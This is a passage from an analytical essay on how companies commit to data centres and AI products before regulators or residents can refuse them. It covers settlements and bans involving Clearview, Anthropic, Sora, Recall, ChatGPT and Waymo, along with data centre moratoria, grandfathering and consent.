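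An appeals court threw out the settlement on 13 July 2026. Maatman, Ryan and Zmick (2026), in *Seventh Circuit Undoes Novel Privacy Class Settlement*, explain that the nationwide class had no separate representative when the lawyers divided the money. Members from four states would have received five or ten shares each, and everyone else one. The states lost on the point most relevant here, because Hamilton (2026), the judge who wrote the opinion, found no inherent problem with a settlement that left out an order to stop.

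By September 2025, Clearview's database held more than 50 billion images, about seventeen times as many as the lawsuit had alleged. That figure comes from a $9.2 million contract with the US immigration agency ICE, recorded by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. US Customs and Border Protection signed a smaller contract in February 2026, according to BISI's *Clearview AI and the expansion of US border security*. After six years of litigation, Clearview has lost most of its private customers and some of its markets, but government agencies now use it and would object if it closed.

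### Anthropic and the pirated books

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries in 2021 and 2022. Three authors sued in August 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that a company may train AI on books it has legally bought, but that this didn't excuse the pirated copies, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). Alsup also wrote that Anthropic could have bought the books but preferred to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog". The remark shows that Anthropic wanted to save itself trouble, not that it was hurrying to act before authors could refuse.

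The parties settled for $1.5 billion, and Alsup gave preliminary approval on 25 September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval* (2025). The US District Court for the Northern District of California granted final approval on 20 July 2026 in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The settlement covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each and requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, except any it has a legal duty to preserve.

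Some authors asked for more, including one who wanted the court to order the deletion of AI models. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín replied that this went beyond the settlement. Deletion might have achieved little anyway, because Anthropic stated in the agreement that it had not used the pirated collections to train any model it had released commercially. The settlement covers only past copying, so authors can still sue over what the models produce or over later conduct.

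The settlement cost Anthropic much more than obeying the law would have. At an assumed $30 a copy, seven million books would have cost $210 million, a seventh of the settlement. At Southaven, by contrast, xAI's largest likely fine was smaller than the cost of waiting for a permit. Still, Anthropic could afford the settlement, which was about 0.8 per cent of the $183 billion at which investors valued the company in the month it announced the deal.

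Most of the downloaded copies earned their authors nothing, partly because the class included only books with a timely copyright registration. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,127 for each work with a claim, and authors generally split that amount with their publishers. A group of 100 authors and publishers opted out and sued separately. Several appeals were pending as of September 2026, five years after the first downloads.

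### Sora 2 and the studios

OpenAI launched the Sora app, with its Sora 2 video model, on 30 September 2025. Users could make videos of well-known film and television characters unless the copyright owners had opted out. Under copyright law, the copier normally has to ask first. The talent agency WME opted out on behalf of all its clients, and Reuters reported that Disney had too.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 3 October, three days after Sora 2 launched, that rights holders would get "more granular control", according to VICE. The new rule would be closer to the one for people's likenesses, which required consent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces sweeping new copyright rule for Sora 2* quotes the same post, in which Altman said that the company had discussed the issue at length before the launch but could "do more than just theorize" with a product out.

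*After successful Sora PR, Sam Altman switches from opt out* (2025), a post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, argued that OpenAI staged the controversy for publicity and dropped its opt-out policy once it had the publicity. The order of events fits that explanation, but it fits equally well if OpenAI underestimated the reaction. No published document settles which is right.

In December, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI and to invest $1 billion in the company. Disney had gone from objector to partner within three months, which suggests that releasing first improved OpenAI's bargaining position. But in March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would end Sora's app, API and website. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) gives Sora's heavy use of computing power as one reason, and Piracy Monitor's *OpenAI to shutter Sora video platform* notes that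 Disney dropped the investment.

The app had reached the top of Apple's download chart, but its maker closed it anyway. The closure didn't end the practice that studios objected to. Piracy Monitor points to similar complaints about Seedance 2.0, a video model from ByteDance, and about the Chinese company MiniMax.

### Microsoft's Recall

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 and planned to release it on new laptops on 18 June. The feature saves a picture of the screen every few seconds so users can search for anything they have seen. Within days, Britain's Information Commissioner asked the company about its safeguards. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, got hold of a test version and found that it stored the text from those pictures where malware on the same account could read it.

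On 7 June Microsoft said that Recall would be off unless the user turned it on, and that it would encrypt the data and require users to prove their identity. A week later it pulled the feature from the launch. Testers received a reworked version in November, and Microsoft made it generally available in April 2025, ten months late.

Recall is the only one of the five cases in which objectors acted before release, and they won the most complete change. It had no customers and no businesses built on it, so a delay did Microsoft little harm beyond embarrassment. The announcement worked as a public notice should, because it described the product plainly, four weeks before release, to people who knew how to check it.

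A remaining objection to Recall is that people who send private messages to its users have no say in whether Windows saves pictures of those messages. The messaging app Signal addressed this in May 2025 by blocking screenshots of its app.

### ChatGPT in Italy

ChatGPT went online on 30 November 2022. OpenAI told a court in Rome that it had released the chatbot as a research preview, to collect feedback from a varied group of users, and had not expected it to become so popular. On 20 March 2023 a fault exposed some users' data. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned the chatbot.

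Within weeks OpenAI published a privacy notice, added an age check and let people opt out of having their data used in training, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* describes a new opt-out form available to people across the EU, not only Italians. The service returned at the end of April, and OpenAI did not have to retrain its existing model.

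The punishment took far longer. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. It found that the company had trained its models without an adequate legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), a civil court, annulled the decision. Under the GDPR, a company with an EU base answers mainly to the regulator in that country. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, twenty days after the Garante brought its charges, and the court held that the case should then have moved to Ireland.

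The Garante had argued that it could still punish breaches that ended before that date. The judge relied on a 2019 opinion by the EU's data protection board, which says such transfers "mainly" concern continuing breaches. She reasoned that "mainly" doesn't exclude finished ones. PPC Land points out that she never decided whether OpenAI had broken the law.

Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, think the ruling is wrong and worry about its effect. They doubt that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had any base there, so possibly no regulator can. On the court's reasoning, the Chinese company DeepSeek, which has no EU base and faces about a dozen European investigations, could end them all by opening one. Nothing in the judgment suggests that OpenAI chose Ireland to escape investigation. It set up the subsidiary on 24 March 2023, before the ban, and many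 technology companies have their European base there. A company with worse intentions could now copy the sequence, though a higher court may rule differently.

### Driverless cars and revocable permits

California requires a permit before a company can run cars without drivers, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can suspend or restrict that permit. In August 2023, state regulators allowed Cruise, which General Motors owned, and its rival Waymo to offer paid rides across San Francisco at all hours, over the objections of city officials. On 2 October, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide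 two days later, and General Motors ended its robotaxi programme in December 2024.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, faced a narrower restriction in November 2026, when the California DMV barred it from freeways about a year after it opened freeway rides to the public. Three of its cars had driven into a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban applies from 11 November to both Waymo's public service and its driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), and will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

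The ban directly covers the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, two of the five areas where Waymo used freeways. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in the other three, which Aguilar Prieto (2026) lists in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* as Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts this as the second such halt of 2026. Waymo's cars still carry passengers on city streets, including in California. Waymo said nobody had been hurt in the construction closure.

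Waymo is popular and well funded, two of the advantages Pollman and Barry identified, but the DMV still stopped part of its service at once. It could do so because the company needed continuing permission and the agency didn't have to win a lawsuit first. The harm was also easy to see and happened where the regulator had clear authority. British and Italian regulators, by contrast, were giving orders to Clearview, a New York company with no staff or equipment in their countries.

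A permit requirement gives power only to the agency that issues the permit. San Francisco's fire chief and transport officials opposed the 2023 robotaxi expansion but had no vote on it. The DMV is a state agency, so its decisions protect San Francisco residents only when state officials agree with those residents.

### Fines, deletion and paying later

Fines on AI releases have been late and small. Italy's fine on OpenAI came almost two years after ChatGPT's launch and equalled about a day and a half of the company's 2024 revenue, which press reports put at roughly $3.7 billion. In July 2026 the Garante fined Character.AI, a chatbot company, only €158,000 for failings that included weak protection of minors, according to the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. A company that expects fines of this size has little reason to delay a release.

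Deleting stored data hurts a company more, because it loses what it took. Deletion works when a court supervises a company that intends to comply, as with Anthropic's pirated files. Without those conditions it can fail, as with Italy's orders to Clearview. Outsiders also can't easily verify that a company has removed every copy.

The US Federal Trade Commission has gone further and ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, whose photo storage app had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The company had to destroy the models and algorithms as well as the photographs. Deletion removes the advantage of having trained first, but it is less useful the later it happens. Companies often replace a model within a year or so, while the cases above took two to six years. By the time of an order, the company may have retired the model and may have used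 its output to train the successor.

Paying people afterwards lets them contest the amount but not withhold permission. An author in the Anthropic settlement could accept about $3,000 or opt out and sue for more, but could no longer refuse to let the company have the book. That is acceptable to many authors, who would have sold a licence if asked, but payment does nothing for a person who never wanted their face in a database.

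Temporary halts achieved more than any of these remedies. Italy's month-long ban led OpenAI to change ChatGPT for users across Europe. In June 2024 Ireland's regulator persuaded Meta to pause plans to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Training began almost a year later, with clearer notices, an easier way to object and filters on the model's output, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. The same regulator went to court in August 2024 to stop X using Europeans' posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Meta's case went best for objectors because the regulator stepped in before Meta had trained on the data.

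None of these remedies affects model weights that people have already downloaded. Italy still bans DeepSeek's chatbot, but DeepSeek has published the model's weights, so anyone in Italy can run the model or use another firm's copy. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, is an earlier example. In December 2023 Stanford researchers found images of child sexual abuse in the dataset from which its developers had drawn training images. Runway, which had published the model, took down its page in August 2024 without giving a reason, but other people's copies are still online.

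The damage is limited because the largest open models need expensive servers, so most people use them through hosting companies, which regulators can act against. Open models also fall behind newer ones, so an old release matters less each year. Unlike customers of closed products, a business that holds its own copy of an open model is protected from the developer cutting off access or raising the price.

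### How well the case for early release holds up

Altman's remark about theorising summarises a serious argument. Neither developers nor regulators can foresee every use of a general-purpose product, so rules written in advance may forbid harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. Delay also withholds benefits from people who would have used the product, and they seldom appear at hearings because they don't yet know what they are missing.

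ChatGPT supports this argument better than the other releases do. OpenAI's surprise at its popularity seems genuine, and the drop in Italian programmers' output suggests that people found it useful. Yet a lawyer could have listed the failings the Garante later identified, such as the missing legal basis and the lack of an age check, before the launch.

Studios had been suing AI companies over their characters for months before OpenAI released the Sora app, so OpenAI could already expect them to object. By releasing the app, it could learn how users would behave and how much control rights holders would accept, and that knowledge helped it strike a deal. The studios bore part of the burden of this experiment without having agreed to it.

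Clearview's claim is the hardest to assess. Police have used its database to identify victims of child abuse, which is a real benefit, and the database would not exist if the company had been required to get consent from every person pictured. But Clearview built it in secret, so the public learned nothing from the early years and could not weigh the benefit against the loss of privacy.

Driverless cars offer the best evidence that some things can be learned only by putting a product into use. Over more than 270 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's own analysis, reported in Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). If that figure is even roughly right, keeping the cars off the road until every rule was ready would have led to more injuries. Nobody could have produced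 the figure without letting the cars drive, which is also how the freeway incidents came to light.

California got that evidence and kept its power to refuse, since Waymo had permission at each step and could lose it. Microsoft did something similar on its own initiative when it released Recall to volunteers first. Both companies learned from use while they could still easily change or withdraw the product. The argument from learning therefore justifies releasing a product early to some people, on terms that allow withdrawal. It gives much less support to collecting data without permission or publishing weights, because a company can do neither on a trial basis.

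## Rules that arrive after the building or the product

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, changing it is cheap, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the harm is plain, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Most governments acted on the lead in petrol only after oil companies had sold leaded petrol for about half a century and car makers had designed engines for it. Collingridge advised choosing technologies that people could correct cheaply if the choice proved wrong, because he didn't expect better forecasts to solve the problem.

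The regulatory window opens when officials know enough to write a sensible rule and closes when changing the project becomes too expensive. If changes become too expensive before officials know enough, there is no window. Collingridge explained why that knowledge tends to come late. Builders can make changes too expensive sooner by building faster or signing up customers earlier, and they can use confidentiality to delay when anyone outside the talks knows enough. If a county first heard of a site built as fast as Colossus 2 when the bulldozers arrived, and took nine months to draft and adopt a noise rule, it would adopt the rule a month after the first computers came on.

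Collingridge's account fits AI products better than it fits data centres. In 2022 nobody, including OpenAI, could have predicted how people would use ChatGPT. But officials know roughly how a data centre affects its neighbours, because thousands already exist. The main things residents don't know are that one is planned and its true size, and the developer knows both.

Governments can still impose controls late, as they did when they removed lead from petrol, though doing so can be expensive. But legislatures are slow. In April 2026, Maine's governor vetoed a bill to pause data centre permits. Its sponsor, Melanie Sachs, said that ordinary legislation introduced the following year could not take effect until November 2027, according to Connecticut Public's *'Incredibly disappointed'* (2026). By then, she said, Maine would be regulating data centres after they had arrived. Developers had planned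 almost nothing in the state at the time of the veto, which could mean there was nothing to worry about, or that Maine would never find an easier time to act.

### What grandfathering spares, and the rush it causes

Grandfathering exempts what already exists from a new rule, or gives it more time to comply. It is fair to people who relied on the old rules, and it makes the new rule easier to pass because existing owners have less reason to fight it. They may gain from the rule, since making new data centres harder to build makes existing ones more valuable.

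Exempting existing owners also gives everyone else a reason to become an owner before the cut-off. Suppose a proposed rule would cost a developer $30 million, and the developer sees a 50% chance that the council will adopt it. The developer could then justify spending up to $15 million to qualify for the exemption, through overtime, early filings or foundations for a building that nobody needs yet. A stricter rule raises that figure. Longer notice makes it cheaper to qualify in time, so the notice and consultation that make a rule fair also encourage the construction it was meant to control.

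The best measurements of such a rush come from wildlife law. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, and a landowner whose trees attract an endangered bird can lose the right to cut them. In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (2003), the economists Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael studied more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990. Owners whose plots were closer to known woodpeckers were more likely to cut their timber, and they cut it younger. These owners were trying to cut before the birds arrived, since the law was already in force. In a 2004 study of the same species, Daowei Zhang found that owners who believed there were woodpeckers within a mile were 25 per cent more likely to cut.

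Two other cases are closer to a rule announced in advance. *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (John List, Michael Margolis and Daniel Osgood, 2006) examines land near Tucson, Arizona, that the government had proposed to protect for a small owl. Owners there developed their land about a year earlier than owners of comparable land outside the proposed area. In Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, landowners heard in early 2006 that federal officials were mapping woodpecker nests. By September the town had issued 368 permits to clear lots, most of them to people without building permits, the Associated Press reported.

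A developer facing a four-year wait for power can't finish a data centre as quickly as someone can cut down trees. But it can rush to file an application, and that is enough in states that protect a project from later rules once its application is filed. Nebius applied in Birmingham 22 days after the city gave notice, which looks like such a rush but doesn't prove one. Miklian's inventory can't be used to measure the general effect because it records announcements by month. Measuring it would require daily counts of filings before and after each cut-off.

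### Who the 2026 pauses cover

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed Executive Order 62 on 14 July 2026, making New York the first state to halt data centre permits statewide. The order, which took effect at once, stops the state's environmental agency from issuing discretionary permits for data centres that could use 50 megawatts or more until another agency finishes a study of the industry's effects. Hochul has spoken of a pause of about a year, but the order sets no deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). It exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research.

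New York's pause does not affect the more than 130 data centres already operating in the state, projects that need only local approvals, or applications that the agency had judged complete before 14 July. An incomplete application has to wait, even if the developer has spent heavily on the site.

The legislature had passed its own one-year moratorium on 4 June, with a lower threshold of 20 megawatts, but Hochul has not signed it. According to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), the bill would exempt projects that had started construction by the day it took effect. A developer with local permits could therefore qualify by breaking ground while the bill awaited the governor's signature. Under the order, an agency's finding determines which projects are exempt, and the cutoff date had passed by the time developers read about it. Hochul's staff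 told Axios, for *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026), that she used an order because it was the quickest way to act. The order was also better designed to prevent developers from starting construction to avoid the pause, though the bill had already given them forty days' warning that restrictions were coming.

Unlike the order, the bill would put some requirements on data centres that already exist, Facilities Dive reports. Developers cannot avoid a rule by building early if it covers existing buildings too.

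The order has weak points. A developer can stay under its size threshold by designing for 49 megawatts. The agency would not say whether the pause covers a former cryptocurrency mine that has requested another 200 megawatts from the grid, according to Gothamist's *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause Under Executive Order* (2026) lists the governor's authority to suspend permits this way among the unsettled legal questions.

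Loudoun County, Virginia, outside Washington, is the centre of the American data centre industry. Its government knows these buildings well but has little room left to act on that knowledge. Until 2025 a developer could build data centres in several of its zoning districts without a public hearing. On 18 March 2025 the Board of Supervisors voted 7–2 to require hearings and a vote on each project, according to McGuireWoods' *Loudoun County Eliminates By-Right Use for Data Centers, Increasing Development Hurdles*. Loudoun County's *Phase 1* explains that the board let certain applications continue under the old procedure if the county had accepted them before 12 February. That cut-off fell five weeks before the vote, so developers could not qualify by filing in the last month.

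Even so, the exemption covered 23 unbuilt data centres. In 2026 two supervisors proposed putting them through the same hearings and a final vote. The board postponed the decision to avoid lawsuits, according to FOX 5 DC's *Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects*, and asked the county attorney for advice. A spokeswoman for the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said the uncertainty would hurt the county's reputation with business. Eighteen months after granting the exemption, the board faced the possibility that withdrawing it would cost the county money.

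On 17 November the Loudoun County supervisors approved a pause on data center applications. Cornfield (2026), in *Loudoun County, U.S. Data Center Capital, Pauses New Data Center Projects*, reports that the pause lasts 12 months and also covers electrical substations. Yurrita (2026), in *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications*, reports that it lasts 10 months.

The pause came with plenty of warning, since the board had first voted to study one on 22 July. Its legal basis is also doubtful. Virginia localities have only the powers the state gives them, and the county attorney told the board that moratoria are generally unlawful there outside narrow circumstances, such as a water crisis. Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026) reports that he also doubted a pause could cover projects that staff approve without a board vote. The 23 exempted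 projects are of that kind, so the pause probably does not cover the buildings that neighbours most wanted to stop. Stafford County, also in Virginia, concluded that a moratorium was not legally feasible and kept processing 11 applications, according to Potomac Local News' *Stafford County Processes 11 Data Center Applications as State Budget Fight Looms* (2026).

Memphis considered a one-year moratorium in the autumn but chose a short pause instead, according to Building Design+Construction's *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium* (2026). The pause applies to new development, so it does not affect Colossus 1, which had been running there for more than two years by then, or Colossus 2, which had been running for about one.

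### Extra time under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages over several years. Companies that make general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, had to start meeting its documentation and copyright duties on 2 August 2025. Makers of models that were on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

There is little sign that companies rushed to release models before 2 August 2025 to get two extra years to comply. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after that cut-off. One release doesn't prove much, but companies replace their models so quickly that few from before August 2025 will matter by 2027. The Commission couldn't fine model makers until August 2026 anyway.

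The exemption for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit, matters more because their makers face the Act's heaviest duties. A system already on the market when those duties begin is exempt unless its maker significantly changes the design. If public authorities use the system, its maker must comply by August 2030.

The EU AI Act's duties for most high-risk uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Amendments in 2026 moved that date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The European Commission had a decent reason to ask for the delay, because the technical standards companies need to comply weren't ready. But the cut-off for the exemption moved with the start date. A hiring tool that goes on sale in the autumn of 2027, when the Act will be three years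 old, will be exempt from the high-risk duties as long as its maker doesn't change the design.

That condition also gives the maker a reason not to improve the tool. American power companies had a similar reason to keep old coal plants running for decades, because a new plant or a major overhaul would have been subject to the Clean Air Act's rules for new sources.

| Rule | What it spares | Warning before the cut-off |
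|---|---|---|
| Loudoun's 2025 zoning change | Certain applications accepted before 12 February 2025 | Cut-off fell five weeks before the vote |
| New York's order | Applications judged complete before 14 July 2026 | None, but a similar bill had passed 40 days earlier |
| New York's unsigned bill | Projects under construction when it takes effect | However long the governor takes |
| EU, general-purpose models | Models on the market before 2 August 2025, until August 2027 | One year |
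| EU, high-risk systems | Systems on the market before December 2027 or August 2028, unless redesigned | More than three years |

### Closing the window from above

A higher level of government can also shorten the window. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centres that cost at least $500 million or add more than 100 megawatts of demand, by streamlining environmental reviews and making federal land available. Few data centres need a federal decision, so the order reaches fewer projects than its title suggests. The EPA's looser reading of what a builder may put up before getting an air permit probably affects more projects.

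A second order, in December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some states with the loss of broadband money, and asked for a federal statute to replace the state laws. Under the order, that statute should leave certain subjects to the states, including child safety and most regulation of data centre infrastructure.

The president can't cancel a state law by order; only Congress or a court can override one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a ten-year block on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and Congress was still debating whether to block state laws in the autumn of 2026. But the threat of a lawsuit may persuade a state legislator to wait, and products keep gaining users in the meantime. Supporters of a single national rule are right that one large state can end up setting terms for people who never voted for its legislature.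 Their argument would be stronger if the national rule came first, because blocking state laws before Congress has written its own leaves a period with no state or federal AI law to stop a project or product.

States can also stop towns from applying their own rules to data centres. West Virginia's House Bill 2014, signed in April 2025, bars counties and municipalities from enforcing ordinances that would limit data centres the state has certified as "high impact". A few weeks earlier, residents of Thomas and Davis, two small towns in Tucker County, learned from an air permit notice that a company wanted to build a gas plant nearby to power a data centre. Town ordinances can't stop a certified project there, so residents have to challenge it through the state permit process and the courts.

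There is a reasonable case for overrides, because a town that bears the noise while a whole region uses the computing may refuse a project that would benefit most people. An override is easier to defend when the state has held its own hearing on the project, because somebody then had the chance to refuse it.

Not every state is moving in this direction. In September 2026, Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, signed an order that limits state assistance and expedited permitting for data centres (Obando, 2026, *Virginia's new data center rules raise questions for construction*).

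### Keeping the decision open

A council can avoid setting off a rush of applications while it writes rules by halting them first and holding hearings afterwards. California law allows this by a four-fifths vote if the council finds an immediate threat to public welfare. The halt lasts 45 days, and the council can extend it to a total of two years after a public hearing. Imperial County used this power in June 2026.

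In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that a temporary freeze on building doesn't automatically require compensation. Landowners around Lake Tahoe had sought payment for a freeze that lasted 32 months. The majority reasoned that if communities couldn't afford moratoria, owners would hurry to build before the planners had finished, which is the rush that Lueck and Michael measured.

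Builders get no hearing before a surprise halt, which seems tolerable for 45 days and much less so for two years.

*Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026), from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argues that pauses may quiet residents for a while but won't slow projects already under way. For a pause to work, it argues, officials have to use the time to collect data, make companies disclose more, and bring legislators, industry and residents together. It also warns that broad long-term bans could damage the digital economy.

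Brookings is right that a pause on its own changes nothing, and SemiAnalysis's count of how little planned capacity the moratoria delay supports the point about projects under way. But Brookings presents oversight as an alternative to a pause, and the two are hard to separate. Brookings itself notes that estimates of data centres' effects vary widely because companies don't disclose their figures. A developer waiting for a permit has much more reason to disclose them than one that has already started building. Most local pauses are meant to allow time to write standards, according to Aton (2026) in *Coming to a county near you*, and Nashville used its pause that way.

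Forbidding site work until a decision is final protects only the decision on that project, not decisions across the county. In December 2023, for example, Prince William County approved the rezoning for the Digital Gateway, a since-abandoned plan for 37 data centres beside Virginia's Manassas battlefield, and neighbours sued. On 17 November 2025 the state's Court of Appeals barred the developers from disturbing the land until the case ended, reversing an earlier decision that had let work go ahead, according to Construction Owners' *Court Halts Digital Gateway Construction in Virginia*. When the court ruled against the rezoning the following spring, there was no half-built campus to argue about.

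More than two years passed between the county's approval and that ruling, and a developer with a lawful project would have lost that time too. A ban on site work therefore becomes less fair the longer the courts take. A rule that causes less delay would let the builder start during an appeal if it waived any legal right based on what it spent in the meantime. Whatever it had built might still sway a judge, but the builder couldn't make the town pay for it.

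With a restoration bond, the builder pays a surety company before work starts to guarantee the cost of clearing the site, which was R in the formula for half-built projects. Federal law has required this of coal mining companies since 1977. In the worked example, restoration cost $10 million, so at an assumed premium of 2 per cent a year the bond would cost $200,000 annually, a tiny part of a data centre's budget. It would remove a council's fear of having to clear a half-built site, but it would not protect the council from a claim for lost profits. Regulators also have to set the bond high enough, because several coal states set theirs too low and taxpayers paid to clean up abandoned mines.

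Early disclosure is the cheapest of these tools. New York's unsigned bill would require hearing notices to give residents a project's expected power and water use and its public subsidies, DLA Piper reports. The main cost of disclosure, higher land prices, mostly disappears if developers don't have to disclose until they have the land under contract. But disclosure doesn't give anyone the power to refuse a project, as Gilroy's residents found.

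### Permission in stages

Utah is taking a more gradual approach to AI that prescribes medicine. A state-approved pilot that began in October 2026 lets Nolla Health's AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can prescribe only a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The state had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

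This takes some physicians' time and holds the company to a slow start, but the state learns about the product while few people depend on it. If none of 500 patients suffers a serious reaction, the true rate is probably below 0.6 per cent (the statisticians' shortcut is to divide three by the number of patients). A harm that affects one patient in a thousand would have about a 61 per cent chance of not appearing among the 500. A test of that size is good enough for acne creams, but Utah would need a longer first stage for drugs that can kill.

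Staging works in Utah because each prescription is a separate small commitment, and ending the pilot would waste very little. In construction, staging can make a project harder to stop, as it did on the Cross-Bronx Expressway, where the finished ends became the argument for building the middle. A county that approves a data centre one hall at a time stays free to stop only if each hall can pay its way without the next. If the developer sizes the substation and the gas line for ten halls and builds two, the other eight will look cheap because the infrastructure for them is already in place.

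### When the project goes elsewhere

All these tools take time, and builders say they will use that time to build elsewhere. Contractors and business groups said so within a day of Hochul's order, according to Thibault (2026), in *New York contractors decry state's data center moratorium, the nation's first*, and Hughes and Chayes (2026), in *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York State*. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) reports that the order stopped $10 billion of development. Getlen (2026), in *New York's Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses*, argues that a twelve-month delay can feel extremely long in financial terms for buildings that already take a long time to build and power.

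Developers do move projects, so the threat is real. How much it should count differs for neighbours, the county and the country. Neighbours who don't want the building lose nothing if it goes elsewhere. The county loses tax revenue and construction jobs, which may be a serious loss for a poor county with no other offers. The country keeps most of the capacity, because it gets built in another state. Loudoun can pause with less risk because so many companies want to be there, while Maine might not get another offer.

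A project that leaves a county with organised opponents is likely to settle in one without them, where residents are easier to forget and fewer of them are watching the agendas. Neighbouring places reduce this effect when they adopt pauses at the same time, which has partly happened around Washington. Venable reports that Montgomery, Frederick, Baltimore and Prince George's counties in Maryland all adopted pauses in 2026, as did Front Royal in Virginia.

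A national pause would prevent developers from avoiding a local pause by building elsewhere in the United States. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed one for large AI data centres, to last until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law. Brookings reports that the bill has gained little support, partly because opponents fear that the computing would go to China.

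## Public consent after the fact

Waiting periods, bonds and staged permits delay builders, and the delay is justified only if the neighbours' agreement matters. Builders who start first often expect to win that agreement later, once the project has shown its benefits or the dispute has subsided. Whether this later agreement counts as consent depends on what consent requires.

### Four requirements

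The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) calls on governments to seek free, prior and informed consent to projects on indigenous land. The same standard is useful for any town facing a large project. People are informed if they know what the builder plans, how big it is and what it will cost them. Consent is prior if they have time to check the builder's claims and organise before the decision. It is free if saying no would stop the project without consequences they can't bear.

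A fourth requirement is that the people who bear the harm have some say, either directly or through officials who answer to them. Towns rarely agree unanimously, so consent here means a decision made in either of these ways, not the agreement of every household.

| Form of early commitment | What it mainly removes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy until officials have voted | Information and time | Beaver Dam, Wisconsin |
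| A legal right to finish, gained before opponents organise | The power to refuse | Trenton, Ohio |
| Spending on things nobody can resell | The power to refuse at a bearable price | The Cross-Bronx Expressway |
| Running equipment before the permit | Time, and much of the power to refuse | Southaven, Mississippi |
| Releasing a product before rules exist | A say for people it harms who don't use it | Clearview AI's face database |

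A builder can meet most of these requirements without having consent, as in Gilroy, where residents could read the file but no elected body voted.

### Ratification and resignation

If someone signs a contract in your name without permission, you can adopt it afterwards. Lawyers call this ratification, and it generally binds you only if you knew the important facts and were free to reject the deal.

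Voters can ratify a project in the same way, but once building has started they are deciding whether to finish it. Like the authority in the worked example, they may sensibly finish a project that they would have refused at the start, so a yes vote doesn't show that they would have agreed to begin it. A no vote is more informative. Austrians who voted against running the finished Zwentendorf reactor did so when they had the most to lose by refusing.

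Resigned people stop objecting because they expect to lose, and from outside their silence looks like acceptance. Ngata and colleagues (2025), whom Koyama and colleagues cite, interviewed Americans who were surprised by how fast data centres had changed their area and had no hope of keeping the quality of life they had expected.

Even a sincere change of opinion can be hard to interpret. The psychologist Kristin Laurin found in 2018 that San Francisco residents viewed a ban on selling plastic water bottles on city property more favourably just after it took effect than just before, though they had barely had time to experience it. Some of the approval a project gains after opening may come from the same tendency to accept whatever already exists.

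### The case for building first

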